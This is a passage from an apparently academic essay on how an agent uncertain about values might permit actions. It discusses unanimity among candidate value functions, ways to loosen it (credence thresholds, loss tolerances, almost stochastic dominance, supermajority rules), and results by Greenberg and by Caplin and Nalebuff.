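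Suppose two parties each have one unit of resources and value resources logarithmically, so every doubling is worth the same. New technology could raise the total from 2 to 2,000. If they share the total equally, each gains $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. If one party seizes all the new resources, it gains $\ln 1999 \approx 7.6$ and the other gains nothing. Fighting is therefore worth the risk only for a party with more than a 91% chance of winning. If the total only doubled, from 2 to 4, a 63% chance would be enough.

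This leaves out the damage a fight could do, which makes sharing even more attractive. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler's 2024 essay on the same idea, adds that people who try to grab a huge share risk provoking opposition, and that some desires can be fully satisfied.

The argument is weaker for people who care about their position relative to others. Suppose each party's value is the logarithm of its own resources minus $k$ times the logarithm of the other's. If both become a thousand times richer, both gain as long as $k$ is below 1. But if one becomes a thousand times richer and the other only ten times, the second party gains only if $k$ is below one third. At $k = 1$, whatever one party gains the other loses, so no amount of growth can benefit both.

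Directly opposed values are a bigger problem. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that people who care mostly about themselves can all gain by jointly paying for something they all value morally. Suppose each of a million people values a unit spent on a shared cause at one thousandth of a unit spent on themselves. Nobody would contribute alone, but if everyone gives one unit, each gets a benefit worth 1,000 units spent on themselves. Somebody who thinks the cause is as bad as the others think it is good would lose about 1,000 units and veto the plan.

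Greater power can also bring out disagreements that didn't matter before. *Convergence and Compromise* compares a view on which pleasure makes a life good with one on which satisfied preferences do. Better health is good according to both. But a life optimised for pleasure might become a uniform state of bliss with hardly any preferences left, which could be worse than an ordinary life according to the second view. If the new resources can be divided between the two views, the outcome may still be better according to both, unless the ideal lives on one view are bad according to the other.

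Drexler's argument is therefore a good reply when parties mainly compete for resources, and it shows that an action can have very large effects without meeting opposition. It doesn't answer Mogensen, because a thousandfold increase in wealth may make extinction more likely under some admissible probability distribution.

### Agreement after reflection

Another way to reduce disagreement is to correct people's mistakes before comparing their wishes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, but only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". He later explained that "coherent" is a limit on what the system may do, not a prediction that people's wishes will agree. If those wishes lead to several different outcomes, the system should keep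 acceptable ones open rather than choose among them.

This is looser than the unanimity rule in one respect, since Yudkowsky didn't require everyone to agree. But reflection doesn't always create agreement. Support for Mongin's bridge, for instance, would no longer be unanimous if the traditionalists learned that the bridge would transform their way of life.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says the two main problems with the proposal are that it would be extremely hard to implement and that human values may not converge. It also reports that Yudkowsky considered the 2004 version obsolete almost at once, because it confused a procedure for starting an AI with a description of a nice place to live.

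### Dropping improbable candidates

If neither premise gives way, the agent can loosen the rule. In the marsh with all four candidates, only the two paths are licensed. Suppose the trustees give credences of 45% to visitors, 27% to jobs, 20% to wildlife and 8% to grazing. Three simple changes have different effects:

| Looser rule | Options allowed besides the paths |
|---|---|
| Drop candidates with less than 10% credence | Reed cutting, closed lagoon |
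| Let any candidate lose up to 1 | Visitor centre, closed lagoon |
| Let one candidate in four object | All three |

The simplest way to stop absurd candidates from blocking everything is to exclude those below a credence threshold. (Mogensen mentions that a distribution could belong to the set to some degree, and a threshold would turn that degree into a yes or no.) But the result depends on how finely the agent divides its candidates. If the trustees replace the wildlife candidate with separate ones for birds, fish and insects, each with under 7% credence, the threshold removes all three. The visitor centre could then pass even though candidates with a combined credence of 20% rank it below the default.

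It is safer to limit the total credence that the agent may drop. With a limit of 10%, the trustees could remove only one of the three wildlife candidates, and the other two would still block the centre. If exactly one candidate is right and the credences are sound, the right one remains in the set with at least 90% probability. But the agent loses protection against unlikely disasters, because it drops a candidate without considering how large the loss would be if that candidate were right.

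### Tolerating small losses

The agent could instead ignore small losses, but this requires a scale for every candidate value function, which the unanimity rule does not need. In the table, the visitor centre's −1 for wildlife is within the limit only because of the units the trustees happened to use. The limit could be set as a share of the gap between the best and worst options, as Lockhart did for moral theories, but then the verdict would depend on options nobody intends to choose.

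Small losses also add up. Suppose one project scores +0.5 on one candidate value function and −1 on another, and a second project scores −1 and +0.5 on them respectively. If the rule allows a loss of up to 1 per project, both projects pass, but together they lower the score on each candidate by 0.5. The agent can prevent this by capping the total loss on each candidate, measured from the original default. Once the loss on a candidate reaches the cap, the strict rule applies to it again.

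### Almost stochastic dominance

Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, drop candidate value functions for being extreme rather than improbable. In their example, you choose between a certain dollar and a gamble with a 99% chance of a million dollars and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble doesn't stochastically dominate the dollar, since it is slightly less likely to pay at least a dollar. For gambles over money, stochastic dominance is the same as unanimity among all value functions that never fall as money increases. One such function, which rises up to a dollar and then stays flat, ranks the certain dollar higher.

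Leshno and Levy exclude functions whose slope varies too much. For a chosen number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and one half, the steepest slope may be at most $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ times the shallowest. Now plot each option's probability of paying at least any given amount. Let $A$ be the area where the gamble's curve is above the other option's, and $B$ the area where it is below. The least favourable function has its steepest slope throughout $B$ and its shallowest throughout $A$. So all the remaining functions rank the gamble at least as high exactly when

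$$B \le \varepsilon\,(A + B).$$

In the example, the gamble falls short by one percentage point over a range of one dollar, so $B$ is 0.01, and $A$ is about 990,000. The gamble is better unless the value of an extra dollar varies by a factor of more than 99 million.

The rule can also describe how a choice changes over time. In another of their examples, stocks have a 90% chance of returning 12% a year and a 10% chance of returning 5%, while bonds have a 60% chance of returning 9% and a 40% chance of returning 7%. From these returns, $A/B$ is 16.5 after one year and about 160 after two, so more and more value functions favour stocks as the period gets longer, though some favour bonds however long it is. Leshno and Levy's table gives figures less favourable to stocks, which these returns don't reproduce.

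Multiplying a value function by a constant doesn't affect the ratio of its slopes, so this rule avoids the problem with tolerances. But it works only when outcomes lie on a single scale such as money, and somebody has to choose $\varepsilon$. Leshno and Levy suggest choosing it with an experiment that raises the top prize until, say, 95% of people choose the gamble. The rule can also exclude ordinary functions, such as the logarithm when an outcome of zero is possible, because its slope there is infinite.

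Leshno and Levy's version for risk-averse people contained an error. Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013), in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*, compare a gamble that pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 otherwise with one that pays 3 with probability 3/4 and 1 otherwise. The original test implies that every permitted function ranks the first gamble higher at $\varepsilon = 1/5$, but they found a permitted function that ranks the second higher. They corrected the test, and the result above for increasing functions still stands.

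### Approval by a share of candidates

The last approach permits a change if it is an improvement under a large enough share of the candidates. This can permit far more changes than dropping the least probable candidates and requiring an improvement under all the rest. Suppose the weights on 100 features have a joint normal distribution. If the agent drops the least probable 5% of candidates, a change passes only if its estimated gain is more than 11.2 times the standard deviation of that gain. If the agent instead requires each change to be an improvement under 95% of candidates, the gain needs to be only 1.6 standard deviations.

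The difference is that the 5% of candidates that count an action as a loss can change from one action to the next. Suppose there are 20 actions, each a loss of 20 according to a different 5% of the candidates, with no overlap, and a gain of 1 according to the rest. Each action has 95% support, but all 20 together are a net loss of 1 according to every candidate, since 19 gains of 1 don't offset one loss of 20.

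The agent can also swap options in an endless cycle. If three candidates rank three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two candidates rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. With 100 candidates and 100 options arranged in the same way, each swap in the cycle is an improvement under 99 candidates. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) point out in *On 64%-Majority Rule* that, without restrictions on preferences, only a 100% requirement excludes such cycles.

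When the options are points in space, a lower requirement can sometimes work. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, describe a result that Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979. Call a situation stable if no alternative is preferred to it by more than the required share. With $d$ things to adjust and suitably continuous and convex preferences, a stable situation always exists if the requirement is at least $d/(d+1)$, but may not exist if it is lower. With a thousand things to adjust, guaranteeing a stable situation therefore takes a requirement of about 99.9%. The worst case has $d+1$ candidate value functions whose favourite points are the corners of a triangle or its equivalent in $d$ dimensions. From any point inside, a move towards one of the faces is an improvement for all but one of them.

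McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, show that a point is stable under simple majority only if voters' gradients are remarkably balanced, with every cone containing the gradients of as many voters as the opposite cone does.

### The 64% rule

Caplin and Nalebuff found that much less than Greenberg's share is enough when the candidates resemble each other sufficiently. In the simplest case, each candidate ranks points by their distance from its favourite, and the favourites are spread evenly over a convex region. At the average of all the favourites, no alternative wins more than

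$$1 - \left(\frac{d}{d+1}\right)^{d}$$

of the candidates.

| Things to adjust | Highest support against the average point | Greenberg's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 56% | 67% |
| 3 | 58% | 75% |
| 10 | 61% | 91% |
| No limit | 63.2% | 100% |

To see why, compare the average point with any alternative. The candidates that prefer the alternative have favourites nearer to it, so those favourites lie beyond a flat boundary halfway between the two points. A parallel boundary through the average point would have more favourites beyond it. In 1960, Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex region leaves at least $(d/(d+1))^d$ of it on each side. In a triangle, such a cut parallel to one side leaves 4/9 of the area in the smaller triangle and 5/9 next to that side, so almost 56% of candidates prefer a tiny move towards that side.

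If the favourites are denser in some places than others but the density is concave, we can treat the density as an extra dimension. The limit then comes from the next row of the formula, so with one thing to adjust it is 56%. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) also gives conditions under which the average candidate's favourite is unbeatable under a 64% rule.

A looser rule could free an agent that unanimity had stopped completely. If the favourites fill a disc, the unanimity rule permits no move from any point inside it. Under a 64% rule, the agent can keep taking small steps towards the centre until it is about 22% of the radius away.

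However, the theorem fails if the candidates form separate groups. Suppose 70% of them rank one point highest and 30% rank another highest. The average lies between the two, but 70% would approve a move from the average to the larger group's top point. The agent would end up at that point even if the smaller group ranked it far below the average.

The worst case may also be less serious when an agent controls only a few of the things its candidate value functions depend on. Crès and Ünver start from Greenberg's worst case with $n$ political issues, but assume that party ideologies limit the choices to a few randomly chosen dimensions. As $n$ grows, the average point almost surely becomes stable under simple majority.

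Any rule based on shares also needs a reason to count the candidates in a particular way, because hypotheses about value, unlike people, have no natural number of votes. Copying a candidate changes nothing under the unanimity rule, but it can change the result under a 64% rule. If a developer trains 100 reward models from one pretrained model and five from another, the first group gets 95% of the votes, even if all 100 share the same error.
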